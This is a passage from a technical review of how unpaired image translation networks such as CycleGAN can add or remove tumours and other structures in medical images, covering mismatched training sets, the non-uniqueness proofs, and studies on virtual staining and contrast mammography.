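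The classifier was weak, but its errors probably made the trend look smaller than it was. Suppose it was right 80% of the time on both healthy and tumorous slices. It would label 20% of the translated slices as tumorous if none of them had a tumour, and 80% if all of them did, so a true rise from 0% to 100% would look like a rise from 20% to 80%. The errors could create a trend only if they changed with the target mix, for example if networks trained on more tumours also left more tumour-like blemishes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the growing tumours are visible in the published images without any classifier.

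Each point on the curve comes from a single trained network, and retraining can change the result considerably. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that the appearance of tumours varied greatly between CycleGANs trained with identical settings. The trend across the eleven networks is therefore more reliable than any single value, such as the one at 70%.

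The mixes at the two ends are deliberately extreme, and Cohen and colleagues call their opening illustration a caricature. Few hospitals would assemble one collection only from healthy people and the other only from cancer patients. But the tumour counts also rose at intermediate mixes, and the minimum number of errors grows in proportion to the mismatch. If 50% of source images and 55% of target images contain tumours, a model that matches the target distribution perfectly must still add a tumour to at least one in ten images of healthy brains.

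### Images for diagnosis and images for training

Cohen and colleagues recommended against directly interpreting translated images, for example by doctors, without proper tools to verify the translation. They noted that several groups were working towards such use, translating MRI to CT, CT to PET and unstained to stained tissue. In *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, a review of 164 publications on cancer imaging, Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) also warn that these methods can put patients at risk in the clinic. Their example is a hypothetical network that converts scanned film mammograms into digital ones. If the digital collection contains more cancers than the film collection, the discriminator may learn to treat malignancy as a sign that an image is real, and training would then push the generator to add it.

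The 2018 recommendation did not cover data augmentation, in which developers add translated images to the training set of another network, such as a tumour classifier. Cohen and colleagues said they did not want to discourage that work. The distinction makes sense because a developer can test the finished classifier on real scans with known diagnoses and discard the synthetic images if they do not help, while a doctor looking at one patient's translated scan has no equivalent test.

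But hallucinated features also cause problems in augmentation, because a translated image usually keeps the label of its source. If the translation adds a tumour to a slice labelled healthy, the classifier learns from a mislabelled example, as the nucleus-finding network did when its labels marked nuclei that were missing from the images. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* found that variation between CycleGAN runs harmed tumour-outlining networks trained on their output.

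Translation can also preserve a tumour but give it the wrong brightness. *Cross-modality (CT-MRI) prior augmented deep learning for robust lung tumor segmentation* (2019) describes networks that turned CT scans into MRI scans for use as training data. The researchers compared the brightness of tumours in the translated scans with that in real MRI scans, using a divergence that is zero when two distributions agree. The divergence was 1.69 for plain CycleGAN and 0.069 for a version with a tumour-focused loss.

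More recent results support this. *Pairing-free Group-level Knowledge Distillation for Robust Gastrointestinal Lesion Classification in White-Light Endoscopy* (2026) reports using CycleGAN and SynDiff, another unpaired method, to fill in missing endoscopy images. Classifiers that used the synthetic images gained little, and on some measures did worse than those trained only on the real pairs. The researchers think this happened because the translation changed colours and overall style but neglected the structure of the blood vessels, which matters for diagnosis. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) also concludes that invented objects "significantly impair downstream tasks". So the exemption for augmentation is reasonable only if developers test on real images, preferably against a version trained without the synthetic ones.

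### Matching the two collections

Developers can avoid the forced errors in an unpaired network by giving each known condition the same share of both training sets. Those shares don't have to match the mix of later patients, because a generator that has learned the correct translation can apply it to any mix. But a generator trained on mismatched sets will repeat its errors in use. If it adds a tumour to 60% of healthy training images, it will also add one to about 60% of similar scans from healthy people at a screening clinic, even if only one visitor in a hundred is ill.

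Matching two sets of images by hand is slow. Xie, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Unaligned Image-to-Image Translation by Learning to Reweight*, describe how an earlier group made a set of cartoon faces to match a set of selfies. That group started with 69,926 images of cartoon characters, extracted 27,073 faces with a detector, and then picked out 3,500 female faces by eye. With medical images, an expert would have to do the last step.

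The alternative is to learn the weights during training. Bińkowski and colleagues added a network that sets each image's weight in the adversarial loss. In one of their digit experiments, half of the images in one set were zeros, compared with about a tenth in the other. The weights of the zeros fell in the first set and rose in the second until their totals matched, and the digits mostly stayed the same after translation. An earlier version that weighted only one side was unstable and sometimes put all the weight on a single image in a batch. Xie and colleagues also learn weights, on the assumption that images with a natural counterpart in the other domain are easier to translate. In their cartoon experiment, the weights of pictures without a face fell close to zero.

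Weighting can reduce the influence of tumours to zero when only the target set contains them. If only the source set has tumours, there are no target tumours to weight more heavily, so someone has to find T1 scans that show the disease.

Matching by hand also requires labels for every feature to be matched. Two collections with equal shares of tumours may still differ in strokes, patient age, or an unrecorded abnormality. The inequality applies to each feature separately, so balancing the tumours does not correct a difference in strokes. Learned weights do not need labels, but they can only rebalance what the training images contain. Neither approach can handle a disease absent from both collections, and the L1 network trained without tumours shows that even perfectly matched pairs do not solve this.

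## Proof that the CycleGAN loss has many perfect solutions (2018 to 2020)

Balancing the two training collections removes the forced errors, but other translations can still score as well as the correct one. An example with single numbers in place of images shows why. Let the source numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target numbers one with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Suppose the correct translation is G(x) = 10 + 2x, which F(y) = (y − 10)/2 reverses. Now consider a second pair:

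$$G'(x) = 10 - 2x, \qquad F'(y) = \frac{10 - y}{2}$$

The source distribution is symmetric about 0, so −x has the same distribution as x, and the outputs of G′ have the same distribution as those of G. F′ also reverses G′ exactly, so both pairs have zero cycle loss. Even an ideal discriminator could not distinguish either set of outputs from real target numbers. But G sends 1.5 to 13, while G′ sends it to 7. If the numbers were lesion sizes relative to the average, G′ would make every large lesion small and every small lesion large.

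This error can occur without a hidden signal. Adding 0.1 to the output changes the reconstruction by 0.05 for either pair, so the noise test of Chu and colleagues would give the same result for both.

The same thing can happen with healthy and diseased scans. Suppose half the images in each domain show a tumour, and each of these has an equally common healthy twin that is otherwise identical. A generator could swap each image for its twin and then translate it faithfully. The outputs would match the target distribution exactly, but every diagnosis would be wrong. F could translate back and swap the twins again, so the cycle loss would be zero.

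The share of images with tumours doesn't have to be one half. If 1% of the images in both domains show a tumour, a generator can swap them with another 1% that are healthy. Every patient with a tumour then loses it, and one healthy person in 99 gains one. The share of outputs with tumours is still correct, but every tumour is false. Having equal shares in the two domains ensures only that a perfect match adds as many tumours as it removes.

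Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport*, point out that two collections of n images have n! one-to-one pairings, all of them perfect solutions under the CycleGAN loss. For 32 images, that is about 2.6 × 10³⁵ pairings. Zhu and colleagues introduced the cycle loss to narrow the choice, but it excludes none of these pairings, because a generator that produces each target image exactly once is already reversible. The cycle loss still discourages imperfect solutions such as mode collapse. With continuous distributions, it also excludes generators that match the target distribution but give the same output for different inputs.

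Lu and colleagues tested this on two synthetic sets of 32 images, each image showing one vertical line at a different position. CycleGAN paired the positions in no recognisable order, and the pairing changed with the network's initial weights and training settings.

### The theorem of Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, proved that these examples are instances of a general rule. It rests on the measure-preserving automorphism, an invertible map φ from a domain to itself that leaves the overall distribution unchanged. For every set A of images in the domain,

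$$P(\varphi(x) \in A) = P(x \in A)$$

Changing x to −x is an automorphism of the source distribution in the numerical example, and exchanging twins is an automorphism of the brain scans. Leaving every image unchanged is a trivial automorphism.

Suppose the pair (G, F) has zero CycleGAN loss. Then the pair that uses G(φ(x)) in one direction and φ⁻¹(F(y)) in the other has zero loss too. The proof checks each part of the loss. Since φ(x) has the same distribution as x, G(φ(x)) has the same distribution as G(x), which is that of the target domain. By the same reasoning φ⁻¹(F(y)) matches the source domain. The two round trips give

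$$\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

$$G(\varphi(\varphi^{-1}(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y$$

because F and G reverse each other. The new generator also differs from the old one whenever φ is not trivial. If G(φ(x)) and G(x) were always equal, applying F to both would give φ(x) = x.

Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that exactly one automorphism leads from any perfect solution to any other. For perfect pairs (G, F) and (G′, F′), this automorphism is φ(x) = F(G′(x)), since G(φ(x)) = G(F(G′(x))) = G′(x). There are therefore exactly as many perfect solutions as automorphisms of the source domain.

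If the correct translation is one-to-one, every other perfect solution is equivalent to swapping the source image for another image from the source domain and translating that one correctly. The output can then be a flawless scan of anatomy that the patient does not have. Such a phantom structure need not look artificial, and a better discriminator would not remove it. CycleGAN's actual discriminator classifies small patches, so it checks less than the full distribution and cannot exclude any of these solutions either.

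### Whether real images have automorphisms

The theorem matters little unless collections of real images have automorphisms other than the trivial one. Moriakov and colleagues showed that, under mild technical conditions, any distribution with a continuous part has infinitely many automorphisms. Some of them, for example, exchange two separate pieces of the distribution that have equal probability. Real images vary continuously in lighting and object size, so their distributions should qualify. But such an exchange can be so abrupt that a neural network might never learn it.

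They therefore also looked for smooth automorphisms. Suppose a smooth, reversible function f makes each image from a list z of independent standard normal numbers. Rotating z leaves its distribution unchanged, so for any rotation R the map

$$S = f \circ R \circ f^{-1}$$

is a smooth automorphism of the images. It finds the list behind an image, rotates the list and makes a new image from the result. Moriakov and colleagues considered the assumption reasonable for natural images because Glow, an image generator built from reversible functions, had been successful.

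*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) similarly uses rotations to construct infinitely many perfect CycleGAN solutions, one for each angle. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) needs fewer assumptions. It proves that a continuous, non-trivial automorphism exists whenever the distribution has a continuous density that is positive throughout a simply connected region (one that is in one piece and where any loop can shrink to a point).

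Because rotations can be arbitrarily small, the perfect solutions include continuous families. A generator could move gradually from the correct translation to a wrong one while the loss stayed at zero, so training would not correct it.

None of these proofs identifies which visible features an automorphism would change. One automorphism might slightly alter a scan's brightness, while another might move a lesion. The proofs show that non-uniqueness is almost universal, but not how often it produces a phantom tumour.

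### How far the identity loss helps

An identity loss can make some of the wrong solutions more expensive. Moriakov and colleagues added one with weight α and called the total the extended loss. They proved that

$$\mathcal{L}_{ext}(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F) \leq \max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}_{ext}(G, F) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x) - x\|$$

where φ is a smooth automorphism with a smooth inverse, and C limits how much φ⁻¹ can stretch the distance between two images. If G and F already match the distributions and reverse each other perfectly, C drops out. Replacing the correct solution with the wrong one then raises the loss by at most 2α times the average distance that φ moves an image.

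For a small lesion, that distance is tiny. If twins differ only in a lesion that covers 400 of 65,536 pixels and changes their brightness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average change over all pixels is about 0.002. Exchanging the twins therefore adds at most 0.004α to the loss per pixel. If the correct translation between two types of scan changes the average pixel by 0.1 in each direction, it already contributes 0.2α, and the phantom lesion adds less than 2% to that.

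Moriakov and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for very different medical modalities. With such modalities, the identity loss is large even for a good translation, and a developer has to give it a small weight to get reasonable images. Many wrong solutions therefore have a total loss only slightly higher than that of the correct one.

Their formula compares G(x) with x and F(y) with y, so it penalises every change between an image and its translation. The original identity loss of Zhu and colleagues, which applies G only to target images, offers even less protection in principle. If no image belongs to both domains, a generator could return every target image unchanged, giving an identity loss of zero, and still translate every source image wrongly.

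In the numerical example, the identity loss's ability to separate the correct pair from the flipped one depends on the distance between the domains. With the formula of Zhu and colleagues, the identity loss is 25.0 for both pairs, with a difference of about 0.002. If the target mean were 0 instead of 10, the correct translation would be 2x and the flipped one −2x, with identity losses of 2.0 and 6.0. The term helps when the domains nearly coincide, which is hardly the case for CT and MRI.

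### Permuted digits and mirrored brains

Moriakov and colleagues tested whether a network would learn a non-trivial automorphism by training a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into itself. They drew the source and target images at random from the same collection, so the two domains had the same composition. The natural solution is to leave every digit unchanged. They used a separate classifier to identify the digits before and after translation.

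The network tended to permute the digits. For instance, it turned 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, and the return generator reversed the swap. Moriakov and colleagues suggest an explanation: if a network represents which digit an image shows separately from the handwriting style, any reordering of the ten digits gives an automorphism, provided the digits are equally common. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orderings is correct. An identity loss would have excluded the others here, but only because the two domains were the same.

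Their other experiment used BRATS2015, a later edition of the tumour benchmark in the study by Cohen and colleagues. They trained CycleGANs to translate between T1 and FLAIR scans, with four different weights for the identity loss. They supposed that flipping brain images from left to right would leave the distribution nearly unchanged, and tested this by flipping the finished outputs and recalculating the loss. They also compared the flipped and unflipped outputs with the true scans, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

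$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the output and the true image. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. A drop of 10 decibels means the MSE is ten times as large.

| Measure | Identity weight 0 | Identity weight 10 | Identity weight 20 | Identity weight 40 |
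|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 3.36 |
| Loss, flipped | 1.01 | 2.31 | 4.62 | 11.27 |
| PSNR, T1 to FLAIR | 23.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| PSNR, T1 to FLAIR, flipped | 15.4 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| PSNR, FLAIR to T1 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| PSNR, FLAIR to T1, flipped | 15.6 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping raised the CycleGAN loss by only about a fifth, from 0.83 to 1.01. But PSNR for the translation from T1 to FLAIR fell from 23.8 to 15.4, which means the squared error rose about sevenfold. A flipped scan shows a tumour in the wrong half of the brain, adding a phantom structure on one side and omitting a real one on the other.

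At an identity weight of 10, flipping multiplied the loss by five. The loss includes the weighted identity term, so only losses at the same weight are comparable. The term works well against flips because T1 and FLAIR scans show the head in the same position, and a flip changes a large part of the image. Yet the unflipped translations barely improved, gaining less than one decibel at any weight. The networks had not been flipping brains; Moriakov and colleagues added the flips after training. Their experiment therefore shows that the CycleGAN loss alone would do little to prevent mirrored outputs, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

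Since the loss does not prevent such errors, Moriakov and colleagues suspected that the network architecture does much to prevent them. They still advised against using CycleGAN to translate between substantially different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

### The simplicity hypothesis

Three years earlier, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), at Tel Aviv University and Facebook AI Research, had tried to explain why CycleGAN and similar methods often work. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, they noted that a network could turn every striped handbag into a chequered shoe and every chequered handbag into a striped shoe without increasing either loss, yet in practice networks usually keep the stripes. They hypothesized that the correct translation is close to the simplest map that matches the target distribution, and that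 researchers choose networks just large enough to learn that map but too small to learn the alternatives.

They defined a map's complexity as the number of layers in the shallowest network that can compute it. In their smallest example, the source is a horizontal line segment and the target is the same segment at a greater height. Infinitely many maps take the source to the target, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them, one that preserves the points' left-to-right order and one that reverses it.

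The hypothesis narrows the infinitely many solutions to two, but one of them is the mirror image. In the numerical example, 10 + 2x and 10 − 2x are equally simple, so preferring simple maps does not rule out the wrong one. Galanti and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and attributed the reversed cars in the DiscoGAN experiment to this kind of symmetry.

Their main theorem limits the number of essentially different simplest maps to the number of approximate automorphisms that need at most twice as many layers as the simplest map, counted in whichever domain has fewer. The proof assumes that a network's function determines its weights, apart from harmless rearrangements. They could prove this assumption only for networks with one hidden layer. They expected simple automorphisms to be rare because natural images seldom have near-perfect symmetries. The existence proofs of Moriakov and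 colleagues do not contradict this, because those proofs put no limit on complexity.

Galanti and colleagues also searched for automorphisms by training DiscoGAN to translate collections of faces, shoes and handbags into themselves, with a reward for changing the images. They found none. Shallow networks left the images nearly unchanged despite the reward, somewhat deeper ones altered the background colour, and the deepest made changes that the return generator could not undo. This result fits the hypothesis, but the permuted digits are harder to explain, because leaving an image unchanged seems to be the simplest map. The generator in the digit experiment, however, compressed each image through a narrow layer and redrew it from the resulting code, so drawing a 6 from the code for a 2 may be hardly more complex than redrawing the 2.

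Galanti and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the depth of DiscoGAN's generators. They measured the discrepancy (how far the outputs as a collection differ from real target images) and used a face-recognition network to measure the similarity between each face and its translation. The table shows results for two of their six tasks.

| Layers | Discrepancy, removing glasses | Similarity, removing glasses | Discrepancy, blond to black hair | Similarity, blond to black hair |
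|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.323 | 0.470 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.159 | 0.391 | 0.214 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.347 | 0.092 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 14 | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

Going from eight layers to ten hardly changed the discrepancy but cut the similarity by more than half on both tasks. The deeper networks produced equally convincing faces that looked much less like the people in the source photographs. DiscoGAN's reconstruction losses did not prevent this. When Galanti and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to stay close to the output of a six-layer one, the similarity for removing glasses recovered to 0.283.

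Networks trained with the adversarial loss alone still produced faces that clearly resembled the input. They also translated successfully between shoes and line drawings, but failed to turn handbags into matching shoes. So for some tasks, the network preserves content without cycle-consistency.

However, the paper reports a similarity of 0.103 in one table and 0.280 in another for eight-layer networks that turn men's faces into women's, and it does not explain the difference. If both figures are correct, two networks of the same depth can differ as much as networks of different depths.

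### What the architecture contributes

Part of what Galanti and colleagues call simplicity comes from the way designers build these networks. CycleGAN's generator contains residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + v_n(x_n)$$

Training normally starts with small weights, so at first each residual block adds only a small correction to its input. U-Nets, the networks in the BRATS2015 experiment, have skip connections that carry detail directly from the early layers to the late ones. De Bézenac and colleagues argue that both designs favour outputs close to the inputs, and that this unstated preference selects one solution from the many that the loss allows.

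They tested the idea by changing the scale of the initial weights. On a simple two-dimensional task, CycleGAN recovered the correct pairing of points with a scale of 0.01, but not with a scale of 1. They also trained a residual network to translate one normal distribution into another with a different mean and variance, much like the numerical example. The points moved along nearly the shortest paths when the initial weights were small, but moved chaotically and didn't keep their pairing when the weights were large, even though the loss was the same in both cases.

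A preference for small changes favours the correct translation in the numerical example, because the average squared distance between x and its translation is 101 for 10 + 2x and 109 for 10 − 2x. But the smallest change is not always correct. De Bézenac and colleagues shifted and rotated a two-dimensional cloud of points to make the target, and CycleGAN matched the clouds with a smaller movement than the true one, so it paired the points wrongly.

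They made the same point with digits. One domain contained 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the other contained the reverse. A network can match the domains by moving each digit to the other side, or by leaving it in place and turning it into the other digit. Which of these the user wants cannot be determined from the images. CycleGAN consistently changed the digit, so its outputs were correct 99.9% of the time if the aim was to preserve position, and 0% if the aim was to preserve the digit.

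Doctors need the translation to preserve disease, and a preference for small changes does little to ensure this. It helps prevent the network from flipping or rotating the brain, but residual blocks and skip connections still permit a small phantom lesion because it leaves nearly all of the image unchanged. The two experiments by Moriakov and colleagues also do not isolate the effect of skip connections. The digit network lacked them and permuted digits, while the brain networks had them and kept left and right in place, but the images and tasks also differed.

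The architecture also stops helping when the correct translation has to move parts of the image. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) show in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that several existing methods turn a 7 into a different digit when the task is to turn upright MNIST digits into rotated ones. Their remedy, like Shrestha and Fu's, is to supply information about which images correspond, under conditions that make the correct translation provably unique.

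## Evidence from stained tissue, ultrasound and mammography (2020 to 2026)

CycleGAN makes serious mistakes even on ordinary medical tasks, without training sets chosen to provoke errors, as in Cohen and colleagues' work, or brain scans flipped after training, as in Moriakov and colleagues' work. *Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* (de Haan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides an example from kidney biopsies.

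A kidney biopsy usually gets an H&E stain first, and the pathologist often waits until the next working day for special stains that show particular parts of the tissue. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to compute three of these stains from the H&E image. Masson's trichrome shows connective tissue. The other two show basement membranes, the thin sheets that support the cells of the kidney's tubules. PAS colours them magenta and Jones silver colours them black.

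The wall of a tubule is a layer of cells with a basement membrane on the outside and a brush border, a fringe of fine projections, on the inside. PAS and Jones silver stain the brush border only lightly. CycleGAN confused the membranes with the brush borders in both stains, which de Haan and colleagues call "a very significant error". It did better on trichrome, probably because trichrome looks more like H&E.

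Pathologists use the basement membrane as a boundary. In one transplant patient, seeing it clearly let them locate the inflammatory cells relative to the tubules and describe the rejection more precisely. In another patient, two of three pathologists recognised membranous nephropathy, a disease of the kidney's filters, only after a virtual Jones image showed spikes and holes in the membrane. A membrane drawn on the wrong side of the cells could therefore look like normal tissue and still change a diagnosis.

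The networks that produced those helpful images had trained on pairs. De Haan and colleagues photographed the natural glow of unstained tissue and used another network to compute both an H&E image and a special stain from it, so the two matched at every pixel. The training loss included an L1 comparison with the matching stain, and although this term made up only about 1% of the total loss, the paired networks avoided the membrane errors. Both images in each training pair were computer-generated, which *Virtual stain transfer in histology via cascaded deep neural networks* (2022) points out as a weakness.

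Training on paired images did not prevent every error. Three pathologists diagnosed 58 patients from H&E alone and later with the virtual stains added, and a fourth judged the changes. On average, the virtual stains improved 13 diagnoses and made 6.7 discordant, while real special stains improved 15 and made 4.3 discordant. Some of the discordant diagnoses were the pathologists' own mistakes, but in one case blood clots were too pale in the virtual PAS image, and in another protein deposits were too dark in the virtual Jones image. *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (2025) reports a similar fault in a network trained on paired images, which drew a bright glare at a dividing cell.

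De Haan and colleagues showed examples of CycleGAN's errors but did not count them. The later comparisons show what forms the errors take and how much they affect a score or diagnosis, but they also do not report how often phantom structures appear.

### Three possible causes

A virtual stain can be wrong because the network trained without paired images, because its pairs were misaligned, or because the source image lacks the necessary information. Without pairs, the loss may not penalize a wrong translation even when the source image determines the right one.

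Misaligned pairs give the network the wrong target. Suppose a nucleus is 10 pixels wide, and its position in the target image varies evenly by up to 15 pixels to either side. Any given pixel then falls inside the nucleus in at most a third of the pairs, so its median value is background. Predicting the median minimises the L1 loss, so the network gets the lowest loss by leaving the nucleus out.

Missing information causes errors even with perfectly paired training images. Suppose 30% of the cells in a tumour carry a protein, and nothing in the H&E image distinguishes them from the rest. A generator that stains a random 30% of cells produces the right amount of stain, but it wrongly stains 21% of all cells (0.3 × 0.7) and wrongly leaves another 21% unstained, for a total error of 42%. Of the cells it stains, 70% do not carry the protein. Leaving every cell unstained would be wrong for only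 30%, but a discriminator would detect the missing stain, so the adversarial loss favours the output with more errors. The macrophages that moved around in *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* fit this description, since PAS does not specifically show them.

A study can separate these causes only if it changes one of them at a time.

| Comparison | Cause it can isolate |
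|---|---|
| Paired and unpaired training on the same aligned images | Training without pairs |
| The same paired method on aligned and misaligned images | Misaligned pairs |
| Diagnosis with a real target image and with one computed by a network trained on aligned pairs | Missing information |

The kidney study suggests that training without pairs caused the errors. The paired networks drew the membranes correctly from H&E, so the source image must contain enough information to place them. This explanation assumes that the paired networks were not better designed in other ways.

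### Paired and unpaired training on the same tissue

Pradhan, Meyer and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with bowel tissue in *Computational tissue staining of non-linear multimodal imaging*. They scanned 19 specimens with a laser microscope that needs no stain, then stained them with H&E. They trained a version of pix2pix on the aligned images and a CycleGAN on the same specimens without alignment. Both models generated the crypts (small pits in the bowel lining), but CycleGAN left out nuclei that pix2pix included. It did so even on images from the training set, so unfamiliar tissue cannot explain the omission. The design isolates the effect of unpaired training fairly well, though only 13 of the specimens were available for training.

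*Ensuring accurate stain reproduction in deep generative networks for virtual immunohistochemistry* (Walsh, Edwards and Insall, 2022) added a single paired loss term to CycleGAN. The study used bowel cancer tissue and an antibody stain for keratin, a protein that marks the tumour cells. A GAN without the cycle loss invented tissue structures, while CycleGAN preserved the structure but put the stain in the wrong places. This supports the view that cycle-consistency limits invented structures, but it also shows that an output with the right anatomy can still give false information about a tumour.

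The added term is the L1 loss of pix2pix, applied halfway through the cycle. Walsh and colleagues gave it a weight of 50, against 10 for the cycle loss. The overlap between virtual and real stain, measured by the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas), rose from 0.74 to 0.78.

Only the loss changed, so the gain of 0.04 estimates what pairing contributed. This gain is less than a sixth of the distance to a perfect score. The pairs came from neighbouring sections 2.5 micrometres apart, so misalignment may have limited the benefit and lowered both scores. The experiment cannot separate the effect of misalignment from that of missing information.

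### Pairs from neighbouring sections

Most research on turning H&E into immunohistochemistry (IHC) uses such neighbouring sections. The two standard public breast cancer datasets, BCI and MIST, consist of them, and *UNIStainNet* (2026) still uses both for its main tests. Some researchers discard poor matches. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) keeps 3,000 well-aligned pairs from MIST's images of Ki67, a marker of dividing cells, and adds unpaired H&E images for training.

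In their 2025 benchmark, Klöckner and colleagues compared three methods designed to tolerate misalignment. Pyramid Pix2Pix compares the output with the real stain at several levels of blur. ASP gives less weight to areas where the two match poorly, and PSPStain adds losses for the amount of brown stain. The researchers trained each method on MIST for four proteins and also tested the HER2 versions on BCI. HER2 is a protein on the surface of some breast cancer cells that determines whether certain drugs will work.

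The table gives the HER2 results. SSIM measures how structurally similar each generated image is to its paired real image, and higher is better. FID measures how much the set of generated images differs from the set of real ones, and lower is better. The stain difference compares the distributions of brown intensity and is zero if they are identical.

| Method | SSIM, MIST | FID, MIST | Stain difference, MIST | SSIM, BCI | FID, BCI | Stain difference, BCI |
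|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid Pix2Pix | 0.349 | 154 | 0.774 | 0.624 | 316 | 0.748 |
| ASP | 0.304 | 177 | 0.827 | 0.510 | 205 | 0.732 |
| PSPStain | 0.263 | 54 | 0.746 | 0.462 | 177 | 0.971 |

Pyramid Pix2Pix had the best SSIM on both collections, but its images were very blurred and kept little of the tissue structure. When the reference image is displaced, a blurred image can score higher than a sharp, correct one, so misalignment distorts the evaluation as well as the training. ASP kept the structure, but its images did not look like IHC. PSPStain came closest to the real stain intensities on MIST but was furthest from them on BCI. The MIST scores are somewhat inflated because Klöckner and colleagues chose the best version of each network using the test images.

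In an earlier evaluation, two pathologists gave fewer than 40% of pyramid Pix2Pix's images the same HER2 score as the real ones. This error rate is high for a treatment decision, but its cause is unclear. Every method in the benchmark was trained on misaligned pairs, and any of them may have lacked necessary information. The benchmark did not include CycleGAN, so it does not measure the effect of training without pairs.

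Training on misaligned pairs can be worse than training without pairs. *PRINTER* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared several paired methods with CUT, the unpaired method of Park and colleagues. For HER2, the SSIM between the output and its own H&E image was 0.71 for CUT and 0.29 for pyramid Pix2Pix. For the oestrogen receptor, it was 0.70 for CUT and 0.13 for pyramid Pix2Pix. ASP, a paired method that allows for misalignment, scored about as well as CUT on both, so paired methods can avoid this damage. The comparison provides little evidence about cycle-consistency, because CUT compares each output with its source instead.

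### The same cells in both stains

In *GANs vs. Diffusion Models for virtual staining with the HER2match dataset*, Klöckner, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) used H&E to stain sections from 17 patients, scanned them, washed out the dye and stained them again for HER2 to get aligned pairs. The resulting dataset, HER2match, has 21,172 pairs of images that show the same cells. They trained six models on HER2match and BCI: three GANs (pyramid Pix2Pix, ASP and BCIstainer) and three diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise.

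All six methods produced far better images when trained on HER2match than on BCI. Removing visibly flawed pairs from BCI did not bring a comparable improvement, but it also left less than a third of the training pairs. Because the methods stayed the same, the comparison between the two datasets comes closest to isolating the effect of misalignment. However, HER2match also came from a different scanner and supplied about three times as many training pairs as BCI.

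The GANs generally did better than the diffusion models. Two of the diffusion models often produced the same appearance whatever the input, such as strong staining of the cell membranes. In a real slide, that pattern indicates a HER2-positive tumour, so the false staining could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drugs for a patient whose tumour lacks the protein. One of the two models learned each domain separately, but the other trained on paired images, so unpaired training cannot explain both failures.

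Even the best models did not consistently produce the right amount of stain. Because the cells were aligned, missing information in the H&E images is a more likely explanation. A pathologist cannot tell from an H&E image whether a particular cell carries HER2. In their benchmark, Klöckner and colleagues note that virtual staining depends on patterns that people do not see, and that such patterns may not exist for every protein. The HER2match results do not establish whether one exists for HER2, because 17 patients may be too few for a network to learn a subtle pattern.

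### Virtual contrast mammograms

Contrast-enhanced mammography provides a clearer test of missing information. After the patient receives an injection of iodine, the machine takes one X-ray image at low energy and one at high energy. Subtracting them shows where the iodine has collected, often in the leaky blood vessels of a tumour. Computing the subtracted image from the low-energy one alone would spare the patient some radiation.

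Perre, Alexandre and Freire (2025), in *Are Virtual DES Images a Valid Alternative to the Real Ones?*, measured how well such images help a network classify breast lesions as malignant or not. The classifier always received the low-energy image, a denoised copy of it, and a third image that varied. They trained it 30 times for each type of third image and tested it on 205 image crops from patients who were not in the training set.

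| Third image | Average F1 score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Low-energy image again | 84.67 |
| Real subtracted image | 90.35 |
| Virtual image, U-Net trained beforehand | 85.59 |
| Virtual image, U-Net trained with the classifier | 85.43 |
| Virtual image, CycleGAN | 84.30 |

Adding the real subtracted image raised the score by more than five points, while no virtual image raised it by as much as one. Using three copies of the plain low-energy image gave a score of 85.38, about the same as the best virtual option. Perre and colleagues had aligned the pairs used to train the first U-Net, so neither a lack of pairs nor a large misalignment explains its shortfall.

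There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. The generator computes G(x) from the low-energy image x alone, so for any finished generator

$$P(\text{malignant} \mid x, G(x)) = P(\text{malignant} \mid x)$$

An ideal classifier that already has the source image x gains no information from the translated image G(x). Real classifiers and pathologists are not ideal, so a virtual image can still help by making faint information easier to use. This probably explains how the virtual kidney stains improved diagnoses. But no training method can recover the location of iodine that left no trace in the source image.

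CycleGAN scored 1.3 points below the better U-Net. Perre and colleagues suggest that its adversarial training favours realism over diagnostic detail. The difference is consistent with unpaired training reducing performance, but the two networks also differed in design, and repeated runs of one option varied by about two points. Perre and colleagues also note that earlier mammography studies ranked CycleGAN best on pixel error and structural similarity. Good scores on those measures evidently did not guarantee that the images would help with diagnosis.

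### Extra organs in simulated ultrasound

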